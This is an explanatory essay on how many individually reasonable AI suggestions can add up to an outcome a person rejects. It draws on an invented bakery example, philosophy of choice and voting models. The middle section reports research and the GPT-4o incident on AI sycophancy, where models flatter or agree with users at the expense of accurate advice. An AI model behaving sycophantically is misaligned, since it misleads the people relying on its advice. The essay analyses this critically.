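# Where a long series of accepted AI suggestions can lead a person

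## How approving every step differs from approving the result

Someone working on a long project, such as a thesis or a small business, may consult an AI assistant for months, accepting some of its suggestions and rejecting others. Whether a long series of accepted suggestions can lead to a result the person would not have chosen is partly an old question in the philosophy of choice and partly a new empirical one.

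In an invented case, a woman opens a bakery on her own street because she wants to know her neighbours. Mornings are slow, so she asks an AI assistant for help. It suggests putting the menu online, and she does. It suggests taking orders by message, then joining a delivery service, then dropping the two cakes that travel badly. Deliveries grow. Packed orders pile up on the tables by the window, so she replaces the tables with a packing bench. Fewer people linger, so she opens the counter an hour later, then only at weekends, and hires a packer instead of a second person to serve. After nine months and about thirty suggestions, all of them sensible, she runs a delivery kitchen that makes decent money, and customers no longer come to the counter.

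### Two kinds of approval

Each time, the owner asked herself whether the suggested change was better than leaving the shop as it was that week. When she said yes, she approved only that step. To approve the whole path, she would have had to judge that where she ended up was acceptable compared with where she started and with what else she could have done. She approved thirty steps without ever making that judgement, and nothing in the conversation required her to make it.

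When the bakery owner considered the packing bench, she compared it with a room where earlier suggestions had left bags of bread all over the tables. She could no longer choose the shop as it was in its first month. Each suggestion she accepted changed the starting point from which she judged the next, so she could make thirty honest comparisons without ever comparing the delivery kitchen with the bakery she opened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves someone badly even though each choice seemed well suited to serving them. The standard is the person's "large-scale, ongoing concerns", which for the owner means knowing the people on her street. Such problems can arise even when the person isn't missing any information, though missing information can make them worse.

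The owner might withhold approval of the path because she thinks the delivery kitchen is worse than the original bakery. Or she may think it is better than the bakery, which was struggling, but worse than something else she could have built in nine months, such as a smaller shop with a bread class on Thursdays. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training methods for conversational AI, gives this wider comparison a mathematical form. In its formalism, the best way to continue from a given point must beat both the other continuations from that point and the courses that never pass through it. The owner compared only continuations, because she judged one step at a time.

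### Path dependence, drift and baseline

A process shows path dependence when its end point depends on the order and starting point of the steps, not only on which options were available. Suppose the assistant had suggested the bread class in the first month and the packing bench in the sixth. The class would have filled the tables with neighbours every Thursday, and the owner would have said no when the assistant later proposed removing the tables. The same suggestions in a different order would have led to a different shop. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Page (2006) separated processes in which the sequence of events matters from those he called "phat" dependent, in which it matters only which events occurred. If the owner would have ended up with a delivery kitchen whatever the order of the steps, her case is at most phat dependent.

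Page also objected to explaining all path dependence by increasing returns, where a choice becomes more beneficial the more often people make it. The stock example is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) cites before applying the idea to how people's early attempts with a chatbot shape their later use of it. Page argued that limits on space, money or attention can also cause path dependence. The bakery has only one room, so putting the packing bench where the tables stood is enough to cause it, even if the bench doesn't become more profitable with each decision that favors delivery.

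He also distinguishes what happens in a given period from where things settle in the long run. History can decide the first without deciding the second, which limits how much the order of suggestions can explain. Which parts of the American West gained people in 1852 depended on where settlers had moved in the previous three years, but people would probably have reached California with or without a gold strike. Similarly, the order of the suggestions might decide whether the counter closed in May or in August, even if changes in the street's trade would have closed it either way.

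Drift is gradual movement of a person's plans, text, beliefs or preferences away from a baseline, and the term means little until someone names that baseline. Two obvious baselines for the owner are her first aims and the shop she would have had without the assistant, and they can lead to opposite conclusions. If the office block across the road empties and every bakery nearby, including hers, turns to delivery within the year, she has moved far from her first aims but hardly at all from where she would have been without the assistant.

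*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a "gradual, often unnoticed shift away from a baseline condition" towards a state that would not typically arise on its own. The last part of that definition includes a claim about the cause. The paper presents a framework and no new data, so a looser definition without that claim is safer for reading evidence, because the cause still has to be shown.

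### What makes the case puzzling

The owner understood each suggestion. Nobody deceived her, and the delivery figures were right. She could have refused at any point, and sometimes she did. If any of these conditions had been missing, this would be a familiar case of poor explanation, fraud or pressure. But the counter closed even though the usual protections against those problems were working throughout.

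This case differs from learning, though the two can look identical from outside. After two hundred mornings, a baker may discover that she prefers ovens and spreadsheets to small talk, and be glad to end up in the same delivery kitchen. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) uses G₀ for the target a user first describes and Gₜ for the target the user endorses after a long interaction. For example, a designer who first wants visual simplicity may come to care more about accessibility after looking at alternatives. If G₀ and Gₜ differ, the interaction may have revealed an aim the person already had, or it may have helped create a new one. The paper also predicts that users with similar first targets will end up with different ones after seeing different sequences of proposals, but this is based on theory and is not yet a finding.

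Manipulation requires someone who is trying to bring about the result. If the delivery service had paid to be mentioned, the owner could fairly complain of manipulation. But nobody was trying to turn the bakery into a delivery kitchen, and none of the thirty replies was dishonest.

She also looked at each suggestion before accepting it. An owner who clicks "accept" on everything without reading the steps has not approved them in any useful sense, and the obvious advice to her is to read them. In real use, the difference between these two cases will be less clear. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues describe people handing over the work of comparing options and putting off checks as exchanges become smoother, so someone may well pay less attention to the twenty-eighth suggestion than to the second.

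### Where the suggestions come from

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then on examples of good replies, and then on feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the feedback stage. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the developers rate them using a mix of signals, then adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

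Human judgement enters largely through comparisons. A rater reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one. From many such picks developers fit a reward model, a second program that predicts which replies people would prefer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

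Here r is the score of a reply, σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and x is the prompt or the conversation so far. The score applies only to the next reply and takes the earlier conversation as given. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether software passes its tests. Advice on running a bakery can't be checked this way, and Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models remain valuable for such open-ended tasks.

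The finished model also uses the earlier exchanges in a conversation as part of its input when it writes the next reply. By the sixth month the owner's conversation is full of delivery routes and packaging, so one would expect the model's suggestions to be about those too.

One possible by-product of this is sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If the owner's costings are right, telling her so is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only in contexts that call for correction, qualification or resistance.

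People often attribute AI sycophancy to the human ratings used in training. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's comparison data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters chose.

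Newer work suggests that the ratings contribute less to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored three openly documented models on three sycophancy tests at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

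Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between replies. People more often preferred the more agreeable reply, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Among votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, however, the margin reached 23.4 points when the user had made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim. On this evidence, raters can reward sycophancy, but much of it is present before models are trained on their preferences.

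A long project can also push the AI toward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 people and found very uneven results. A memory profile distilled from those chats raised overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro but caused no significant change in GPT 5.1. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tested software that carries notes from one session to the next, also reports that this kind of memory may increase sycophancy.

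### Rating replies and rating paths

None of the thirty suggestions has to be sycophantic for the bakery to end up where it did. Raters comparing two replies about where to put the packed orders will prefer the one with the better storage idea, and they cannot know that the tables were the point of the shop unless the conversation mentions it.

Lang and colleagues similarly argue that, within a single conversation, a rater cannot easily tell whether a direct answer or a question back to the user is better without seeing how the exchange unfolds. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, add that high scores at every turn do not guarantee a high score at the end. Their example is an article whose introduction and conclusions are each helpful in isolation but do not fit together. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) reports a simulation in which individually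 acceptable replies harmed the conversation over five turns. Language models stood in for both the user and the judge, so the result shows that this can happen but provides little evidence about people.

A counselling reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, but when Baldo and colleagues trained a model on the reward model's score alone, about 60% of its replies came to open that way.

OpenAI ran into this problem in its own product. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions evolve over time. In a longer account, OpenAI said that the update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually.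 Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Developers have methods that look further ahead than a single reply. Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating the next few turns with an artificial user. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, describe scoring single responses as the dominant form of training on human feedback, and train their own mental-health chatbot partly on whether users return within a number of days. Both methods improve on scoring a single reply, but they cover far less than nine months. Wu and colleagues also treat the user's goal as fixed, so their method doesn't account for changes in the goal itself. The bakery owner came back for every one of her thirty suggestions, so a measure based on return visits would count her case as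 a success.

### What would justify the worry

The bakery example is invented, so it shows only that a person can approve every step without approving of the result. To show that assistants actually lead people astray in this way, someone would have to establish three separate things, each with its own evidence.

If the series itself affects where a person ends up, the end point should change with the order of the suggestions. If the same thirty suggestions turn a bakery into a delivery kitchen in any order, the problem is the suggestions themselves or the market for bread, and the series has little to do with it. A natural test is to give similar people the same suggestions in different orders and compare where they end up.

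The person would also have to reject the end point. Change alone is not a harm, since people often seek advice in order to change something. The rejection should survive informed and unhurried thought, so a judgment made on one bad day is not enough. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its model to behave, uses a test of this kind for reliance on the assistant, under which the acceptable forms are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Philosophers disagree about whether to ask the woman as she was when she opened the shop or as she is now, running the kitchen.

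Finally, the assistant would need to have made a difference. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats the effects of AI use as differences from an alternative trajectory, and notes that they may persist, fade or strengthen after the interaction ends. Without the assistant, the owner might have had no advice at all, or a brother-in-law might have persuaded her to start delivering by Easter. Even a complete record of her conversations could not show which, because it covers only what did happen.

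## Philosophical arguments that reasonable steps can add up to a bad result

It isn't entirely clear what went wrong in the bakery case, because the owner couldn't foresee what would happen and the street may also have been changing. Philosophers have studied a simpler case, in which a person knows everything in advance and nothing else changes, but a long series of sensible choices still ends in disaster.

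### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may either turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000 or leave it alone, but he may never turn it down. The increases are so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, though he can easily distinguish settings that are far apart. Before choosing each week, he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was, so he can find out at the start what 1,000 feels like.

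Suppose the dial stands at 412. At 413 he would feel the same and have another $10,000, so he has good reason to turn it. The same reasoning applies at every setting from 0 to 999. If he follows it every week, he reaches the last setting after about nineteen years, with $10 million and severe pain for the rest of his life. He would then gladly give back all the money to have the device switched off.

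White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that we need to explain both what mistake the man makes by going all the way and how it can be rational for him to stop at, say, 300, when 301 feels the same and pays more.

His preferences form a cycle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard rational choice theory represents preferences by giving each option a number, its utility, with higher numbers for preferred options. For this man the numbers would have to satisfy

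u(0) < u(1) < u(2) < … < u(1000) < u(0)

and no numbers can. The theory therefore counts him as irrational, but his preferences look ordinary. Most people would take $10,000 for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse to live in agony for any sum. Quinn thought that most of us are in the man's position in one way or another. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his comparisons with overeating, smoking, and pleasant moments of idleness that add up to a wasted life.

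### How far accepted suggestions resemble the dial

The puzzle doesn't depend on imperceptible steps, as Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, and Elson in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. It still arises if each setting hurts slightly more than the last, as long as the extra pain seems worth $10,000. Many AI suggestions also make a noticeable difference. The bakery owner, for example, could see that the tables were gone.

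The man's habit of comparing each setting only with the next applies much better to the owner's case. White describes his mistake as judging every setting against "the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor", and the owner judged her thirty suggestions the same way.

Quinn's rule against turning back often doesn't apply to people who accept AI suggestions. A writer can restore yesterday's draft, and the owner can take her menu offline in a minute, though it's harder for her to win back customers who now get their coffee elsewhere.

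Being able to undo steps is also of limited help if a person considers them one at a time. Suppose the self-torturer could turn the dial down by repaying $10,000 for each setting. At 1,000, he would feel no difference from 999 and keep the money, by the same reasoning that led him to turn the dial up. To escape, he has to compare 1,000 with a much lower setting, such as 300, and go back in one jump. Similarly, a writer who reconsiders 200 accepted edits one by one may keep them all, yet still prefer her original draft when she reads it from start to finish.

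The self-torturer also knows that the offers will keep coming. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast him with an amnesiac who forgets the earlier weeks, believes that an accidental injury causes his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. The amnesiac ends up at the same setting, but it is hard to call him irrational. The bakery owner is somewhere between the two, because she remembered every change but had no reason in the first month to expect a packing bench in the sixth. If the self-torturer is irrational, the same criticism applies to her only to the extent that she could foresee the series of changes.

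### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn's own answer was that the man should decide at the start where to stop, and then stop there. To choose the place, he should compare only settings far enough apart to feel different, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150. If 300, with $3 million, beats every lower setting on the list, and 350 is worse than at least one of them, then 300 is a sensible target. When he gets there, 301 will look better, but Quinn held that a reasonable plan still binds someone if it correctly anticipated the facts.

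Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with a man who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead, with more money and feeling no worse. The philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that such a man should expect to regret passing 25, because if he doesn't keep to his plan there, nothing is likely to stop him before the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has an obvious reason to stop before the end, whether or not he has planned where. Bratman's prediction may be true of some people because of their psychology, but it doesn't follow from their being rational.

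White's objection is more damaging. The man might never make a plan, because he trusts himself to stop before the pain gets bad, and then not stop. He would have broken no plan, yet he seems to have gone wrong in the same way. The bakery owner made no plan about deliveries either.

White's solution is to drop the plan and keep the comparison behind it. The man may turn the dial only if that turn could have been a step in a plan that was reasonable at the outset. To work this out, he has to ask, for any earlier setting i and later setting j, whether

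pain(j) − pain(i) is worth $10,000 × (j − i)

He can't just compare each setting with the one next to it. At 300, he may find that 301 compares well with 300 but badly with 120. If every higher setting also compares badly with some earlier one, he should stop.

White limits the rule to cases where the person knew enough at the earlier time to plan for the present choice, and where nothing relevant has happened since that they couldn't have foreseen. A thesis writer who lets an assistant smooth one sentence after another can foresee on the first day that accepting every such edit will leave little of her own prose, so under White's rule she should judge the fortieth edit as part of that larger exchange. The bakery owner couldn't have planned for the packing bench in her first month. But once deliveries made up most of her sales, she could see roughly where the business was heading, and from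 then on the rule would have applied to her too.

Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that even the self-torturer could make a useful plan. Trying out a setting doesn't tell him what years of that pain are like, or what several million dollars are worth to someone who is always in pain. Budolfson advises him to keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop.

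He compares this with a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day the player can quit or stay in. Staying in brings $10,000 if the number is higher than the count of days so far, and costs $100 otherwise. Staying in until the first loss is clearly right, but largely because going too far costs only $100. The advice therefore works for drafts and menus but poorly for closing a counter, because by the time the owner can tell she has gone too far, her regulars may have left.

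### Denying that every step is an improvement

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong earlier. As Tenenbaum and Raffman report the argument, they reject the assumption that neighbouring settings are equally painful. Suppose the man tries the settings many times in mixed order and gives each a description, such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He describes setting 0 and setting 1,000 quite differently, so how often he uses each description must change somewhere between neighbouring settings. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence that the second hurts a little more, even if he can't feel the difference when he compares them directly. Since he cares about pain, he should count this extra pain, and at some point it will outweigh another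 $10,000.

There is simple arithmetic behind this reply. If V(n) measures how good the man's life is at setting n, then

V(1000) − V(0) = [V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(1000) − V(999)]

The left side is negative because he is worse off at the end than at the start. At least one bracket on the right must also be negative, so at least one turn of the dial made his life worse. Budolfson gives an economic version of this argument. Each extra $10,000 benefits the man less as he gets richer, while each extra unit of pain is as bad for him as the one before. The net gain from each turn therefore shrinks until a turn does him more harm than good. Economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution.

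The claim that one more turn is always worth it is very tempting even if it is false. Elson explains why by comparing it with the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. He borrows an example of a shepherd who wants to build a pile of stones before nightfall to guide him in the hills. One stone never seems to make the difference, so the shepherd keeps putting off the work and has built nothing by the end of the day.

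Elson then makes the numbers exact. The pile needs 15 stones, each takes half an hour to move, and there are ten hours until dark. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start. The puzzle disappears, because it arises only when it is unclear how many stones make a pile. Elson thinks the self-torturer is in a similar position, since some turn of the dial isn't worth the money but nobody can say which.

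Tenenbaum and Raffman raise several objections to Arntzenius and McCarthy. One is that the man may care only about how he feels now, and not about how he would describe the same setting on other occasions. They also describe a case in which each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. Because the trade-off is the same for every cigarette, there is no tipping point, and standard theory seems to allow a person with stable preferences only to never smoke or always smoke. But smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems perfectly sensible.

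Their other objection concerns a single offer. Barry has chronic back pain, as bad as the pain at some setting on the dial. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse, and he knows there will be no second injection. Surely he may accept. But on the standard theory, whether he should accept depends only on what this injection would do to his life, so he would have to refuse if his pain were at the tipping point.

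White, Tenenbaum and Raffman think that being part of a series can change whether a choice is rational, even when its effects are the same either way. The standard theory implies that it can't. Suppose the delivery kitchen is worse than the original shop by values the bakery's owner held throughout, and only her choices changed the shop. If the standard theory is right, at least one of her thirty acceptances was a mistake by those values, even if she can never find out which.

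### Projects that no single act can ruin

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is necessary. The writer can read one more newspaper article without endangering the book, but if she reasons that way every time, she will never finish it. They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. Someone who has passed six shops has to stop at the seventh, whereas the writer never reaches a point where she has to get back to work.

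They argue that a pattern of actions can therefore be irrational even though no single action in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". A vague project requires a person to do enough of the right kind of thing over the whole period. It also permits them to do some of it at any given moment, even when something else looks slightly better. The self-torturer has two such projects, making a good deal of money and living mostly free of pain. He is rational if he ends up with an acceptable amount of both, regardless of exactly where he stops.

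Knowing the people on her street was a vague project for the bakery owner. She could open the counter an hour later and still know them, and no single suggestion ended the project. Someone who searched her conversations for a bad suggestion would find that all thirty were defensible. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, there may have been no bad one. On Elson's view, one of them did cross a line, but nobody can say which. On either view, someone who examines the suggestions one at a time may miss the problem.

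White objects that this solution doesn't explain when the permission applies. Suppose a power plant near a philosopher's office starts leaking radiation, and she could write her article just as well at home. Writing at her desk is the kind of thing her project needs, but that can't make it reasonable to stay. An obvious fix is to require her to take an option that gains her a lot when the alternative gains her nothing. But the same rule would require the self-torturer to take the $10,000 every week. Likewise, the theory may permit the owner to refuse the packing bench, but it doesn't specify when refusing has become urgent.

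Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people handle such situations all the time. Someone browsing the web before writing an important memo stops while there is still time, without any rule for when to stop. People often do stop in time, but they also miss deadlines.

How much a person can save by stopping late depends on whether the aim is all or nothing or a matter of degree, a distinction Elson draws. A shepherd whose aim is to build a pile of stones gains nothing by carrying a few if there is too little daylight left to finish. But when the aim is a matter of degree, as it is for the self-torturer, someone who has gone much too far still has reason not to go further. If the owner wanted to know her neighbours, refusing even the twentieth suggestion would have saved something. If all she wanted was a shop with tables, that aim gave her no reason to refuse anything once the tables were gone.

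### Accepting the cycle

Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* (2023) is the subject of Budolfson's article, accepts that the self-torturer's preferences run in a circle but holds that they can still be rational. Whatever setting he chooses, he will prefer another, but he can still avoid a terrible one. People compare options in pairs, but they also sort them into categories, such as terrible or fantastic. Andreou's rule is that a rational person doesn't choose from a lower category when a higher one is available. The self-torturer may therefore stop anywhere in the fantastic range, even though the next setting will still look better to him.

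Budolfson replies that standard theory can explain the categories too, since the settings people would call fantastic are those near the peak of the value curve. He also doubts that the man could recognise the fantastic range early enough to use the rule, because someone at setting 15 has no way of knowing whether he has reached it.

The bakery owner might have found the rule easier to use. When the assistant suggested the packing bench, she asked whether it was better than bags of bread on the tables. Under Andreou's approach, she would have asked whether the result would still be a neighbourhood bakery, and she could have answered without locating an exact boundary. But the answer helps only if she still ranks neighbourhood bakeries above delivery kitchens. After six months of thinking about delivery routes, she may have come to rank businesses mainly by whether they pay.

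### Reflection is also a series of steps

The self-torturer wants the same two things throughout, money and freedom from pain. People who work with an assistant for months may come to want different things, and then they have no fixed set of values by which to judge the result. Reflection also takes place in steps, and the order of those steps may affect the conclusion, so the common proposal of asking what people would endorse on reflection may not give a single answer.

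Many philosophers describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's general principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. Someone who notices a conflict revises either the principle or the judgement, and carries on until they find no more conflicts. The method lets the person choose which to revise each time.

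Suppose the bakery owner thinks about what her shop is for. One case that troubles her is an elderly neighbour who used to buy a single roll and stay for an hour to talk. She feels she should have kept a chair for him. Another is the packer, who would lose a job if deliveries stopped, and she feels she shouldn't let that happen.

If she thinks about the neighbour first, she may conclude that the shop exists for the people on the street. She then has a principle that makes sense of one strong feeling, so when she turns to the packer, she revises her judgement about the job and decides to help the packer find other work. If she thinks about the packer first, she may conclude that the shop exists to give the people in it a living. She then treats the neighbour's chair as a kindness for months when there is room. She rejects the delivery kitchen in the first case and endorses it in the second,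 although in both she has the same facts and as much time as she likes, and she ends with principles and judgements that fit together.

The order wouldn't matter if she could hold every case and principle in mind at once and pick the best overall fit, unless two sets fitted equally well. But people consider them more or less one at a time. She could go through the cases again in reverse order and might then notice that her answer depended on where she had started, but she would still have to decide which answer to keep.

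Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines the more general view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith had held this view as his best guess, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions. One assumption that would help is that different ways of reflecting lead to the same values.

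Carlsmith groups his worries under circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". In the owner's case, someone has to decide how much her ideal self knows and whom that self talks to, and this decision already depends on a judgment about what matters. Different reasonable choices may produce ideal selves who disagree. An owner who waits to discover what her ideal self wants may also be putting off a decision that only she can make. He guesses that where people's reflection leads would depend a fair amount on where it starts, though he regards this as an empirical question.

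One proposal, which he finds reasonable, is to improve the reflecting self a little at a time, with each version approving the next. The person then doesn't have to trust a distant and unfamiliar ideal self straight away. But the proposal has the same structure as the dial, because the first version might still be appalled by the hundredth despite every approval in between.

Reflection can still settle many cases. Carlsmith accepts that someone who already values a thing can make mistakes in pursuing it. If the owner still wants to know her neighbours and has just realised that none of them comes in any more, she can see that something went wrong without appealing to an ideal self. People would also reject some outcomes whatever order they reflected in, surely including a lifetime of agony at setting 1,000.

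We can safely say that she would endorse the result on reflection if every reasonable way of reflecting leads her to endorse it. If different ways lead to different verdicts, the claim is true for some and false for others. There is also the question of whether she should reflect as the woman who opened the shop or as the woman who now runs the kitchen. And she may reflect with the help of the same assistant, which after nine months of messages about deliveries might well bring up the packer before the neighbour.

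## Formal models of how small steps accumulate

The bakery owner and the self-torturer both end up badly off through a long series of choices, but their stories don't show how many steps this takes or what it depends on. Simple models with made-up numbers can show both, at least for simplified people.

### The order of proposals

Suppose the bakery owner scores each plan for her shop on income, free time and contact with customers. She accepts a proposal if it scores better than her current plan on at least two of the three. She starts with plan A, and over the year her assistant proposes the other three plans.

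| Plan | Income | Free time | Contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the assistant proposes B, then C, then D, she accepts all three. B brings more income and free time than A, C brings more income and contact than B, and D brings more free time and contact than C. She ends up with D, which brings less income, free time and contact than A. If the assistant proposes C first, she turns it down, because it beats A only on income. She then accepts B and turns down D, whichever comes next. Of the six possible orders, one leads to D, two lead to C and three lead to B.

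The slide can continue past D, with the same three kinds of change taking her from fours to threes and then to twos. After nine proposals, each better than the last on two of the three counts, she could have lost more than half of everything she cares about.

Her rule fails because it counts improvements but ignores their size. Each step gains one point on two scores and loses three on the other, so the total falls by one every time. If she added up the scores, she would reject all three proposals and keep A. Ranking options by a total score rules out the self-torturer's kind of cycle, but only while her way of scoring stays the same, and models of recommender systems allow it to change.

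The three criteria work like three voters deciding by majority. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that a majority can prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, even if each voter's preferences are consistent. Plans A, B and C form such a cycle.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when options vary in several dimensions, such cycles can generally be expected to include almost every option. From nearly any starting point, a chain of majority-approved changes can lead to nearly any other, including some that every voter thinks are worse than the start, as D is worse than A. The proof needs only fairly weak assumptions about what the voters want. The theorem implies that someone who controls the agenda can get almost any outcome without changing anyone's mind.

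Michael Levine and Charles Plott had a chance to shape the agenda when their large flying club was to meet once and choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote. A few hundred possible fleets remained, members had strong and divided opinions, and the two men had preferences of their own. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that control of the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they did not yet know how wide a range. Levine and Plott were trying to influence the result, whereas an assistant that proposes B, C and D in that unlucky order has usually arrived at it by chance.

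### Why such paths are hard to follow

A chain of acceptable steps may exist but be very unlikely to occur. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) worked out in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* how hard it is to lead voters away from the centre of their preferences. In their model, each voter has a favourite point on a map and prefers points closer to it. A median line has no more than half of the favourite points on either side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and it marks the centre of opinion. If its radius is r, one vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre, and k votes at most 2kr. To get close to that limit, the proposals have to swing from one side of the map to the other, which people would probably notice.

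Limiting the size of each step makes outward movement harder still. In one of their examples, r is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current position by more than 6. A single vote can then move the outcome outward by at most 0.58 at a distance of 10 from the centre, and by at most 0.2 at a distance of 30. Moving towards the centre remains easy. This counts against the simplest form of the worry, that enough small steps can take a person anywhere. It applies less well to the bakery owner, because she has no favourite point. She always wants more of all three things, so steps of the same size can keep taking her down.

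Feld and colleagues also point out that parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally puts the existing arrangement into the last vote, so whatever wins the earlier votes must beat it. If the owner compared D with A at the end, A would win on all three counts and she would go back to it. She could still move to B, the only listed plan that beats A. But she can return to A only if it is still available, and by then she may have sold the tables.

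Voters who know the whole agenda in advance can also protect themselves by voting strategically. The owner could have rejected B if she had known that C and D would follow. But she hears each proposal only after deciding on the one before, so she can only judge it on its merits.

### Decisions that limit later decisions

A decision often limits how a person can answer the next question. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) modelled someone who considers a set of linked statements one at a time. The person has an initial inclination about each statement, which is how they would judge it on its own. They follow that inclination unless it conflicts with what they have already accepted, in which case they keep to the earlier decisions. List thinks this rule makes most sense where decisions are hard to reverse, or where people expect someone to honour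 earlier commitments.

In his example, a man is inclined to accept that young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school, and that if so, compulsory national service is not justifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces youth crime, and that if it does, it is justifiable. If he starts with freedom, he rejects national service and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he accepts national service and later has to deny that young people should be free to decide. He has the same inclinations and uses valid logic both times.

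List proved that two orders can lead to opposite conclusions about a statement if, and only if, the person's initial inclinations include a conflict about it. This explains the bakery owner's opposite verdicts about the neighbour's chair and the packer's job. Her commitments conflicted before she began, and the order determined which one she gave up.

In principle, a person can escape this kind of path dependence by having consistent views. But conflicts between views are easy to miss. The man in List's example can believe for years that national service is justifiable if he never works out what his view of freedom implies. List says that how often people's views contain such conflicts is an empirical question.

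Groups have a harder problem, because majority voting can combine the consistent views of several members into an inconsistent set. List imagines a government of three in which each minister wants more spending in two of three areas and nobody wants higher taxes. A majority supports more spending in each area, but all three increases together would require a tax rise. If the ministers vote on spending first, they raise taxes against everyone's wishes, and if they vote on taxes first, they must reject one of the increases. A person who decides by counting reasons for and against is in much the same position as this government, even if each reason is consistent.

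*Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model to explain framing effects, in which different descriptions of the same problem lead a person to different choices. On this account, the person answers several background questions on the way to the main one. An assistant that asks a shop owner "How could you serve more customers?" before "Who is the shop for?" could therefore affect the answer to the second question without giving the owner any new information.

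### Steady bias and random variation

So far each step has been a whole plan or a yes-or-no decision, but many accepted suggestions are much smaller. To see how they add up, suppose a thesis writer lets an assistant edit her prose, and some scale measures how formal it is. On average, each accepted edit makes the text 0.05 points more formal. The standard deviation is 0.2 points, so if the changes follow a bell curve, about 40% of the edits make the text less formal.

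After n edits, the expected shift is 0.05n. The random parts of the edits partly cancel out, so the spread grows more slowly, as 0.2√n.

| Accepted edits | Expected shift | Random spread | Chance that the text is more formal than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
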